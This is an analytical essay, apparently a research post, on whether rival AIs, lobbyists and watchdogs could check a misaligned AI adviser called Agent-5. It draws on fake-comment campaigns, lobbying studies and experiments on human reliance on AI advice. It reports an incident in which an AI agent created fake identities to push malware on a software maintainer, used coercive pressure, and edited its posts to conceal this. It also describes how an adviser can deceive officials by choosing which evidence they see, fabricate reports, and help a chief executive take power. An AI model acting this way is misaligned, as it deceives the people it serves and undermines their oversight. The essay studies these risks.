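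With only five replies, the share of senders who knew nothing about the letters could be anywhere between about 15% and 95%, even if the replies were a random sample. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three people who denied writing had forgotten. He also denied that AI wrote the letters. He had said earlier that the campaign contacted more than half a million people, so about one in 25 would have had to agree, which is plausible. If staff had reached 200 people by telephone and 60% had denied writing, the margin of error would have been about seven percentage points.

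It's also unclear how much the emails mattered. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said they changed the outcome. But Klink was advertising his methods, and he also said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 groups opposed the rules. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had also warned the board to expect a legal challenge.

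Clevinger's denial, if true, shows a weakness in screening for AI text. A letter that a human wrote and sent in a stranger's name would pass every classifier, while a classifier might flag a resident who asked a chatbot to improve her own letter. Such residents are probably becoming more common, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. An agency therefore learns more by asking people whether they authorized a message sent in their name than by working out who drafted it. A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would let agencies ignore AI-generated comments, but it wouldn't make classifiers more accurate at identifying them.

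Officials can sometimes detect a synthetic campaign by replying to the messages. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named as opponents of air-quality rules told a newspaper that they had never sent a comment. Despite this exposure, regulators later recommended delaying rules that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, and the group accused of using AI claimed victory (Green, 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*). SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several American communities receiving many seemingly fake messages against renewable energy.

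Agencies can also limit the damage by giving less weight to the number of comments. An argument about the cost of heat pumps is no better or worse because an AI wrote it, and submitting it 20,000 times doesn't make it stronger. Giving less weight to numbers is harder for elected board members, who reasonably want to know how many of their voters are angry.

### How other campaigns came to light

The largest known case came before modern chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the New York Attorney General found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes about 8.5 million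 of these to the broadband industry, which wanted the rules repealed, 7.7 million to one 19-year-old student, who wanted to keep them, and the rest to unknown sources.

The two sides' fake comments were almost equal in number. But this didn't restore an accurate picture of public opinion, because about 4 million genuine comments were mixed in with more than four times as many fake ones. Opponents who respond to a synthetic campaign with their own may stop it from looking like a majority, but they make it harder for anyone to find out what people think.

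Many people suspected fraud at the time. *Fake Comments* (2021), a report by the New York Office of the Attorney General, describes one comment submitted in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. To prove the fraud, the office had to obtain tens of thousands of internal emails and planning documents, along with bank records and invoices. It published its findings more than three years after the FCC had voted for repeal. Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators caught this campaign because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make convincing comments possible on the same scale. An AI that ran a campaign by itself would also leave fewer invoices and emails between conspirators.

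Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested how legislators respond to better-written fakes. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), they sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators, some written by people and others by GPT-3. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often. A reply doesn't prove that an email changed anyone's mind or even that the legislator read it, since an assistant may answer everything. But the small difference suggests that offices weren't filtering out AI-written emails, even those from a 2020 model that is now very old.

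Ordinary readers also missed AI comments that University of Zurich researchers secretly posted on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as, among others, a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Another AI guessed users' age, gender and politics from their old posts so the bots could tailor their arguments. According to The Decoder, the bots posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that changed their view.

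Neither the moderators nor Reddit detected the experiment. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers told the moderators about it, and Reddit then banned the accounts. The researchers decided not to publish their results, so the deltas are weak evidence of persuasion. The failure to detect the bots is more informative, because the forum's users were experienced arguers who could have checked the posting histories. The dozens of accounts together posted about 15 comments a day, which was apparently too few to stand out.

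In the most recent case, an AI invented identities without being told to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

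In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer refused the code anyway, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it safely in an isolated environment.

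AISI discovered the campaign separately, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then the campaign had been running for up to three days. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It warns that the events were few and happened under unusual conditions, and that it can't be sure when the agent realised its actions were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe it couldn't complete the task without exceeding its limits.

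The maintainer was in a stronger position than the FCC or the South Coast board. A maintainer had to consent before the code could be added, and could reject it for what it did without first proving that the people recommending it were fake. An official deciding whether to trust an AI cannot inspect what he is approving as directly. AISI also says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

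The other discoveries came too late to help much against a fast-moving AI. The Los Angeles Times published its investigation eight months after the South Coast vote, while Agent-5's opponents have less than three months after the memo leaks. Their own AI might speed up the work by reading records and comparing accounts, but it can't make a company hand over its emails or 172 strangers answer a letter.

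### Advice from an AI that doesn't hide

Fear of fake campaigns can also hurt the opponents. OpenBrain could truthfully report that foreign bots were amplifying the backlash against it, and encourage officials to dismiss the genuine anger as well. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, who campaigned for the California rules, told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments people submit, the less credible all comments become.

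Good detection would still restrict Agent-5 somewhat. It could not safely support its advice with thousands of letters from invented voters, or pose as an independent expert who agreed with it. But it rarely needs to do either. Officials know they are talking to an AI made by OpenBrain. A classifier would correctly identify its advice as AI-written, a watermark and a signed record could confirm which model wrote it, and a search for coordinated accounts would find one adviser using its own name. These checks would not show that the advice was slanted, though comparing it with advice from another source might.

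## Who lobbies back, who investigates, and who gets a hearing

Officials can compare Agent-5's advice with other advice only if a person or group offers it. Those opponents need a reason to object, the means to make a case and access to the officials. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades when such opposition appears, and their work helps show how far AI could meet these needs.

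### When opposition forms

People don't automatically organise against a policy that hurts them. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in a 1965 book and again in *collective action* (Olson, 2008), an entry in an economics dictionary. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing, so each person in a large group has a reason to leave the work to others. Small groups organise more easily, partly because they can use selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes.

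Suppose a rule costs a million people $10 each and gives five companies $1 million each. A campaign to stop it would cost $100,000. Stopping the rule would save the million people $10 million in total, but none of them would spend $100,000 to save $10. Any one of the companies would spend that much to defend the rule. If AI cuts the cost of the campaign to $1,000, someone losing $10 still won't pay for it, but someone who stands to lose $2,000 now has a reason to act alone. Cheap AI therefore brings in new opponents mainly where somebody has an unusually large stake.

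Gary Becker, another economist, thought that pressure groups could check one another. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983), the outcome depends on how efficiently each group produces pressure, how many people it has, and how wasteful the policy is. Suppose a subsidy gives farmers $100 million. Taxpayers should fight it harder if it distorts the economy so badly that it costs them $200 million than if it costs them $110 million. By this reasoning, an AI whose success would make almost everyone lose everything should face overwhelming opposition. But people only fight harms they know about, and officials and the public in *AI 2027* disagree about whether Agent-5 is dangerous at all.

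Lobbying can also provoke opposition directly. Groups often lobby legislators who already agree with them, which looks like wasted effort. *Counteractive Lobbying* (Austen-Smith and Wright, 1994) argues that they do it to cancel the other side's lobbying of the same legislators. A group can leave a friendly legislator alone until a rival starts lobbying them. This makes lobbying partly self-correcting, as long as the group finds out what the rival is doing. Opponents of Agent-5 may not find out, because nobody outside the room sees what it recommends to a cabinet secretary over several hours a day.

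In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2012), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper sums up his main finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much voters care. *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of his work, quotes him as saying that when salience is low, managers rely on strong lobbying and on the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), he thought that this kind of politics was still "alive and well".

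American voters now care a great deal about AI. In an exit poll reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters in November 2026 said AI would do society more harm than good. But much of the anger is about visible things such as data centres and lost jobs. The choice of which options an adviser puts in a memo on trade policy still gets little public attention. Officials also defer to Agent-5's expertise more than legislators ever deferred to a company's.

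AI makes it less work to read a bill, draft an amendment and find allies. But it doesn't give a group a motive to act or standing, which is a recognised right to take part, for example by suing or testifying. Officials also still have the same number of hours in a day.

### How 98 lobbying fights turned out

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) chose its issues by sampling lobbyists, whereas studies of lobbying often pick famous fights. The researchers drew the lobbyists from federal disclosure reports, with the most active organisations most likely to be selected, and asked each lobbyist which issue they had dealt with most recently. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to Medicare payments for clinical social workers. Between 1999 and 2002, the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They sorted the participants into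 214 sides, each wanting a particular outcome, and followed every issue for about four years.

Policy remained unchanged on most of the 98 issues, 68 after two years and 58 after four. By then, it had changed significantly on 27 issues and modestly on 13.

Money predicted the winner poorly. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47%, neither distinguishable from chance. One reason is that most sides included both rich and poor groups. Another is counter-mobilization, since a well-funded push for change often met a well-funded defence. On issues where policy stayed the same, the correlation between the two sides' resources was 0.44. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven of these and won six, while challengers had it on twelve and won five.

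Opponents with similar resources often turned up, which supports the symmetry claim. But when they did, existing policy usually stayed in place, and by 2028 in the race ending, the existing policy is to rely on Agent-5.

Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated the separate effects of resources and the White House on a side's chances over two years. In the table, "few" and "many" resources mean the 20th and 80th percentiles of a side's resources relative to the other side's.

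| | Few resources | Many resources | Administration not against them | Administration against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders keep existing policy | 76% | 94% | 88% | 29% |
| Challengers win some change | 17% | 32% | 24% | 6% |

Agent-5's opponents are challengers, and the President backs OpenBrain, so the 6% figure is the closest match to their situation. That chance covers two years. If it were spread evenly, it would be under 1% for the three months they have. Emergencies such as the attacks of September 2001 can change policy much faster, and proof that an AI was scheming might do the same.

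The study also found that a lack of organised opposition was a good predictor that people seeking change would fail. Potential opponents often did nothing because they expected the proposal to fail for lack of attention, and they could still mobilise if it gained momentum. Waiting is sensible with a bill, which has to pass a visible vote, but it works badly against an adviser that gains influence through hundreds of small recommendations, because no single recommendation is alarming enough to make anybody act.

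Other research finds influence less evenly matched. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts these results with those of the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that the positions of top interest groups and industries predicted outcomes on more than 2,000 policy questions substantially better than public opinion did. The two findings may be compatible, because Baumgartner and colleagues mostly compared organised sides with each other, while Gilens and Page compared organised groups with the general public. The Cato Institute's review of the book makes a related point, that money doesn't guarantee victory but does guarantee a chance to compete. Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Investing in Influence* (2023) uses a theoretical model and finds that persuasive lobbying can produce one-sided results even when groups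 compete, because groups differ in resources and organisation and because of cognitive biases.

The data are also more than 20 years old. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the findings still hold. The original sample may also have missed matters that lobbyists preferred to keep private, and it probably undercounted decisions made entirely inside agencies, which are the two areas where Agent-5 does most of its work.

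### Two AI-funded networks in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 are a recent case of counter-mobilization over AI. Both sides used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its largest donors. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

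Public First launched a few months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First's donors include Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
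|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| New York primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, but a tracker that Stan cites shows only $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

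The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, about 42% of their total spending on primaries. Bores came second, although the network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as its rival. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but may still face another advocate of regulation there.

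Leading the Future also lost some support because of the win. According to NDTV Profit, its role in the race mobilised AI safety advocates. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't donate again.

Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The record of 41 wins out of 48 is a poor measure of influence because many of those candidates would probably have won anyway. Committees linked to Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on a competitive Senate race in South Carolina, where their candidate lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In Montana, Leading the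 Future's Republican arm backed Aaron Flint, while a third group, Guardrails Alliance, opposed him. Flint also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises another outlet's report.

Helping a politician win an election doesn't guarantee their support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First has got more for its money in this respect, since the candidates it helped elect include the architects of AI laws in California and Colorado. But its candidates also benefited from public anger about AI, so the results don't show how many would have lost without its help.

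The two networks' spending seems to have roughly cancelled out. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, expected members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. But when neither side prevails, those who want no new law benefit. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That requirement also makes it harder for his side to pass the national law it wants, which would override state laws.

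A rival laboratory and its chief executive had the motive and the money to help the opposition, which gives the symmetry claim some support. But Leading the Future was easy to oppose, because it announced its goals, reported its spending and ran advertisements. The response still took months to organise, and the largest fight came ten months after the launch. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. A laboratory that wants tighter rules for the industry may be less eager to convince officials that nobody can trust any frontier model, including its own.

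### What AI adds to each opponent's work

Besides funding campaigns, rival laboratories can test each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. AI reduces the human work these tests require, because one model can hold thousands of trial conversations with another and pick out the suspicious ones for people to read. But a laboratory needs its competitor's permission to test a model that isn't on sale, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 inside the company.

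Officials also have good reason to discount a warning from a competitor. Companies in the lobbying study dealt with this problem by recruiting allies with a better public image. In a campaign to end a 3% tax on phone bills, telecommunications companies paid the costs, while consumer groups and organisations of Mexican Americans, which also wanted to end the tax, lent their names. The campaign failed, even though the coalition had nearly 100 members and no organised opponent.

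Interest groups outside the industry could gain more from AI because they start with less. In a study by Baumgartner and colleagues, citizen groups spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, compared with just over $1 million for businesses. An AI assistant that reads bills and drafts testimony for a few dollars would close part of that gap. Businesses would still be better connected, since the average business in the study had more than twice as many allies among congressional leaders and in the White House as the average citizen group.

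These groups can do very well when the law gives them a direct say. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. People who live near a proposed data centre can see how it might harm them, and a ballot measure lets them vote on it. The people whom Agent-5 will kill in 2030 can't see the danger in 2027, and they don't get to vote on whether the cabinet should use Agent-5.

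Journalists can use AI to search records that no reporter has time to read. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, uses it to look for leads in legislative hearings, votes and donations. Sledge's analysis of campaign spending matched federal records with independent ratings of how close each race was, and AI can speed up this kind of matching. Both projects depend on public records, but conversations between officials and an AI adviser don't have to appear in any public filing, and a government could classify them.

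A reporter investigating Agent-5 would therefore need a human source. In *AI 2027*, the story breaks because someone leaks a memo. A newspaper's AI could help check whether the memo was genuine and explain the technical evidence, but it couldn't take on the leaker's legal risk. The reporter's editor would also have to think the story mattered. Many of the 98 lobbying issues got almost no press, and a lobbyist for optometrists answered "No PR" when the researchers asked about his media plans.

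Watchdogs have small staffs, so analysis that takes little staff time is especially useful to them. The writer Molly White runs Tech Influence Watch, the tracker that produced the $79 million figure. More ambitiously, Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, imagines giving each citizen an AI delegate that monitors politics and suggests how to vote, an idea Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes in his newsletter *Import AI 451*. This would help with Olson's problem, because a million people who were each about to lose $10 could all find out with very little effort. They would still have to act, though their delegates could make that easier too. Hall acknowledges that campaigns might target the delegates and that a few private companies would own the infrastructure. Delegates also couldn't monitor conversations they had no access to.

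A watchdog is in a much stronger position if it has access to the system, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it caught Mythos 5's campaign of fake accounts. Clark also describes a paper in which Google researchers argue that governments will need their own AI systems to check those of companies. Such a system could examine Agent-5's advice across many offices and detect a pattern that no single official would see. A government would have to give it that access by law, preferably before officials came to depend on Agent-5.

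### When officials can read only a fraction

If every side has AI, officials may receive more well-written arguments than they can read. How much that matters depends on how they choose what to read.

If both sides use AI to increase their submissions by the same factor, neither gains a larger share of what an office reads, but a side that doesn't keep up loses most of its share. Suppose an office can read 100 submissions a week and picks them at random. If it receives 200 from one side and 100 from the other, it reads about 67 and 33 on average. If both sides use AI to send ten times as many, those averages stay the same. If only the larger side does, the office receives 2,000 and 100, and reads about 95 and 5.

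More submissions also hurt anyone who relies on a single important document. The office has a one in three chance of reading a particular researcher's memo when 300 submissions arrive, but only a one in 30 chance when 3,000 arrive. If the researcher sends ten differently worded versions, the chance that the office reads at least one rises to about 29%, but the memo then looks like part of a mass campaign. This problem affects Agent-5's opponents more than Agent-5, because their case depends on a few pieces of technical evidence, while officials learn that Agent-5 is useful by using it every day.

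Real offices listen to people they know rather than reading at random, so lobbyists protect their reputations and avoid changing their arguments from one visit to the next. Relying on known names keeps out synthetic campaigns and favours established lobbyists and respected watchdogs. It also shuts out an unknown engineer with a real warning, unless someone the official trusts vouches for her.

Lobbyists also get time with officials who already share their goals by doing research and drafting for them. In the lobbying study, very few of the officials involved were neutral, and about 40% of all the advocates were government officials. An opposing group could use AI to give a sympathetic senator far more of this help than it could before. That would be more valuable than another thousand letters, because it would help someone who already takes part in the decision argue better. But Agent-5 offers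 the same kind of help to every official, including the sympathetic senator.

An office could have its own AI read all 3,000 submissions and report the ones with new evidence. The researcher's memo would then have a better chance of being noticed than it had before anyone used AI, so more AI on both sides would not necessarily just add noise. But the official would depend on whichever system chose the evidence, which in the race ending would probably be Agent-5.

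When officials can't deal with everything, they often leave things as they are. In the late 1990s, clinical social workers lost separate Medicare payments for counselling in nursing homes, apparently by accident. No one actively opposed them and two members of Congress were helping them, but they couldn't get the mistake fixed during the two years that researchers first followed the issue. One advocate said they often had only "two sentences or two minutes" to describe what clinical social workers do. AI could have helped them make a better case in that time, but it couldn't have gotten them more time with officials.

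Overload would therefore slow Agent-5 down while it still needed officials to approve its wider use, but protect it once they relied on it. Open conflict is probably the opponents' best way to overcome the overload because, as Baumgartner and colleagues observe, conflict attracts journalists, the public and other officials, who may then take sides. The leaked memo has this effect in October 2027. Opponents with limited time would likely achieve more by using AI to find and check one piece of evidence that starts a public argument than by using it to send officials thousands of messages.

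## An adviser that controls what officials see

Even a single piece of well-checked evidence has to reach an official to influence him, and in AI 2027's race ending, most of what officials read probably goes through Agent-5 first. An opponent with an equally good AI could argue just as well and still have much less influence.

In the Oxford experiments, the AI moved opinions by 12.9 points. If an opposing AI is equally persuasive but its case reaches the official only a quarter of the time, its average effect is about 3.2 points. To match Agent-5, it would have to move him by about 52 points each time it reached him, and no persuader in those experiments came close to that. Agent-5 could therefore win this contest without being more persuasive than its opponent.

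### How useful advice leads to control

An adviser gains control over what an official sees by being useful. Its advice works, so the official reasonably follows more of it. He can't read everything people send him, so he asks the adviser to summarise reports and rank his messages. A critic's memo then reaches him as one line in a summary, or after he has made the decision.

An adviser that controls which findings an official sees can mislead him without writing anything false. Suppose four findings favour trusting the adviser and four count against it, and each one doubles or halves the odds that it is trustworthy. An official who starts at 50% and sees all eight stays at 50%. If the adviser shows him all four favourable findings but only two of the others, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. He could correct for this if he knew how the adviser had chosen the findings, but he sees only the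 ones it chose.

A record of good advice is strong evidence that the adviser is competent but weak evidence that it is loyal, because a misaligned adviser that needed the official's trust would give the same advice on almost every ordinary question.

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser was right four times and then argued for a wrong answer. People were on average 95% sure of the right answer beforehand, but 67% followed the AI. Fewer did so when they had not been shown that its earlier advice was correct. Such feedback protects people against an adviser that is always wrong, but it seems to make a reliable one more dangerous if it later deliberately misleads them.

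People's trust in the AI also started high, before it had a track record. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the AI was about as persuasive in the first conversation as in later ones. Trust fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, so Agent-5 doesn't have to earn much trust as long as it avoids visible errors.

### The discredited aide

Cody Rushing describes where this could lead in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. He has run tabletop exercises designed by the team that wrote *AI 2027*, and thinks most players underestimate how persuasive the AIs would be.

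In his example, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime aide is secretly undermining him. The AI tells him so directly, and his chief of staff has also noticed that the aide is often away and leaves much of his work to an AI. An AI has fabricated a think-tank report with graphs showing that the aide's foreign policy advice was consistently bad. Constituents' emails, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue the aide told him to ignore. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI gives him the weakest counterarguments it can find. He remembers that he once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The case against the aide builds over a month and seems to come from several sources, but all of them trace back to the same AI.

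The politician has good reasons to trust this adviser, and no particular reason to check this claim more carefully than the many surprising but true things it has told him. Rushing thinks people miss this when they imagine persuasion as a salesman's pitch. He thinks an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as dropping a trusted aide, though he doesn't think it could convince them that 1+1=3. He deliberately assumes a pessimistic case, in which AIs are hard to train, work together and face no safeguards.

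Rushing answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to matter. He points out that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that xAI's model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The second is that people are stubborn. He replies that people tend to believe what benefits them, and that agreeing with a very capable adviser brings benefits. The third is that somebody will expose the lie. He doubts this, citing how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. That example is less bleak than he suggests, because most people did eventually learn the truth, but it took decades, and Agent-5's opponents have less than three months.

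Rushing is more hopeful about a rival AI that the official trusts equally. It would have to want to expose the lie and be in a position to do so. Even then, he sees several ways the official might react:

- He accepts that AIs disagree and sets up a procedure for reaching an answer anyway.
- He becomes more distrustful of AIs in general.
- He starts to trust one of them far more than the other.
- He realises that his adviser is wrong and trusts it, or all AIs, less.
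- He treats the lie as an ordinary mistake and forgets about it.

The last reaction is quite plausible. When participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment had an adviser that was wrong every time, they noticed the errors but couldn't tell what caused them. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9. A rival AI that catches Agent-5 in a false statement still has to show that Agent-5 lied rather than made a mistake.

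### Persuasion or deference

One commenter on the post objected that AIs would be in much the same position as human technical advisers, who are often biased too and may, for example, exaggerate threats from their own field. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much or too little, and democracies have survived. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems, unless events became so hard to follow that officials had to defer to an AI even with help from opposing advisers. On this view, the danger is the temptation to defer to a very competent AI on every question of strategy, and "persuasion" is the wrong word for it.

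Rushing agreed that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive, because much of its influence would come from visible success and control over information. But he thought human advisers had done limited damage because each reached few decision-makers and officials still judged for themselves whether to believe what they heard. An AI that summarises documents for a whole government would change both.

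The commenter seems right about the word, which makes the symmetry claim harder to defend. If officials follow Agent-5 because it is competent, an outside group gains little from an AI that writes better rebuttals. The group needs an AI useful enough for officials to consult every day. The comparison with human advisers is also reassuring only while officials have several advisers who disagree, and a government that relies on one AI for everything no longer hears that disagreement.

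Alex Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario in which Agent-5 helps a company's chief executive gain political power. He imagined Agent-5 as superhuman at politics, but tentatively thinks it would have a good chance with only the political skill of the best humans, provided it also had very good information about what everyone involved wants and knows, and coordinated influence over all of them. He adds that it matters that the chief executive starts out powerful and isn't "some random guy".

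Only the first of these depends on skill. Agent-5 has the other two because it advises everyone at once. If two senators each ask it privately what they could accept in a deal, it knows each side's terms before they meet. An equally skilled AI working for a newspaper has to guess them from public statements.

A sceptic in the same discussion guessed, with low confidence, that slight sabotage of opponents and mildly slanted media could multiply the odds of a chief executive's takeover by ten at most. The sceptic found the story more plausible after learning how good Agent-5 is at politics in *AI 2027*. Even a tenfold increase in the odds matters a great deal if the outcome was already fairly likely. It raises a 1% chance to about 9%, and a 10% chance to about 53%. A chief executive's takeover is probably closer to the 1% case. Persuading officials to keep using an adviser they like is much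 easier, and may not require a tenfold increase.

### Following biased advice

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came fairly close to testing Agent-5's method of slanting advice slightly. The researchers asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Participants drafted a budget, discussed it with an AI and then revised it. Without telling them, the researchers gave some participants an AI with a liberal bias and others one with a conservative bias.

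Democrats who talked to the conservative AI cut education's share of the money by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal AI cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Noticing the bias didn't reduce its effect, although people who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the participants were allocating imaginary money. Unlike a real mayor, they had no staff and no voters to answer to.

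People also struggle to tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right 75% of the time, and people overrode it in 30.5% of trials, usually mistakenly. They rejected about 28% of the correct advice and only 39% of the incorrect advice, and would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI. So telling officials to be more sceptical isn't enough. If they can't tell which advice to doubt, scepticism makes their decisions worse, and colleagues who defer to the AI will do better.

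Having the AI explain its advice doesn't solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either strangers' incomes or whether students would pass a course, with an AI's advice. When the AI explained its prediction in a short text, people followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy didn't improve.

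Expertise helps people somewhat in catching an AI's errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, experienced tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. Both groups did better on the same kind of question without AI.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice can also stop people from noticing that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, so it is unclear whether the effect is as large with a reliable one. If so, the effect would hurt Agent-5's opponents, because an official who admits he doesn't know is more likely to ask somebody else.

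### What a second opinion changes

In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative after seeing an AI's answer, and some also saw a second opinion from another person. The researchers estimated that a typical participant without a second opinion followed the AI about 79% of the time when it was wrong. That fell to between 49% and 59% if the other person disagreed with the AI. But disagreement also made people reject good advice. When the AI was right, it reduced how often they followed the AI from about 87% to 67–73%. Overall accuracy didn't improve, and decisions often took longer.

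In another experiment, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from a different AI, which made little difference to how they used it. When this second AI usually agreed with the first, it didn't significantly reduce reliance on wrong answers. An institution would therefore gain little from buying a second system that usually agrees with the first.

More advisers can help when each is moderately reliable. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five simple AIs, each right 70% of the time. With three AIs instead of one, people's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in predicting incomes and from about 64% to 68% in predicting who would want a second date. Their accuracy did not clearly improve in predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Five AIs did no better than three. If the AIs' errors had been independent,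 a majority vote of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. But all of them had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

A single dissenting AI greatly affected how often people who started with the correct answer kept it. The table shows the rates when most of a panel of three AIs was wrong.

| Prediction | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
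|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

This supports the symmetry claim, because the dissenting AI only had to be present, not more persuasive than the others. But when five AIs split three to two, consulting them no longer improved people's accuracy. None of these AIs had worked with the participants for months or chosen what else those people saw.

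### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

In theory, several biased advisers can be almost as good as one loyal adviser. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by different drug companies. Each AI wants patients to get well but also prefers its sponsor's drug. If every company has an AI, these preferences cancel out on average.

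Collina and colleagues prove that competition can then give the doctor about as good a result as a perfectly loyal AI would. This mainly requires her interests to be close to some weighted average of the advisers' interests. The advisers must also commit to rules for how they will respond in a conversation, and she must know those rules or be able to test the advisers beforehand.

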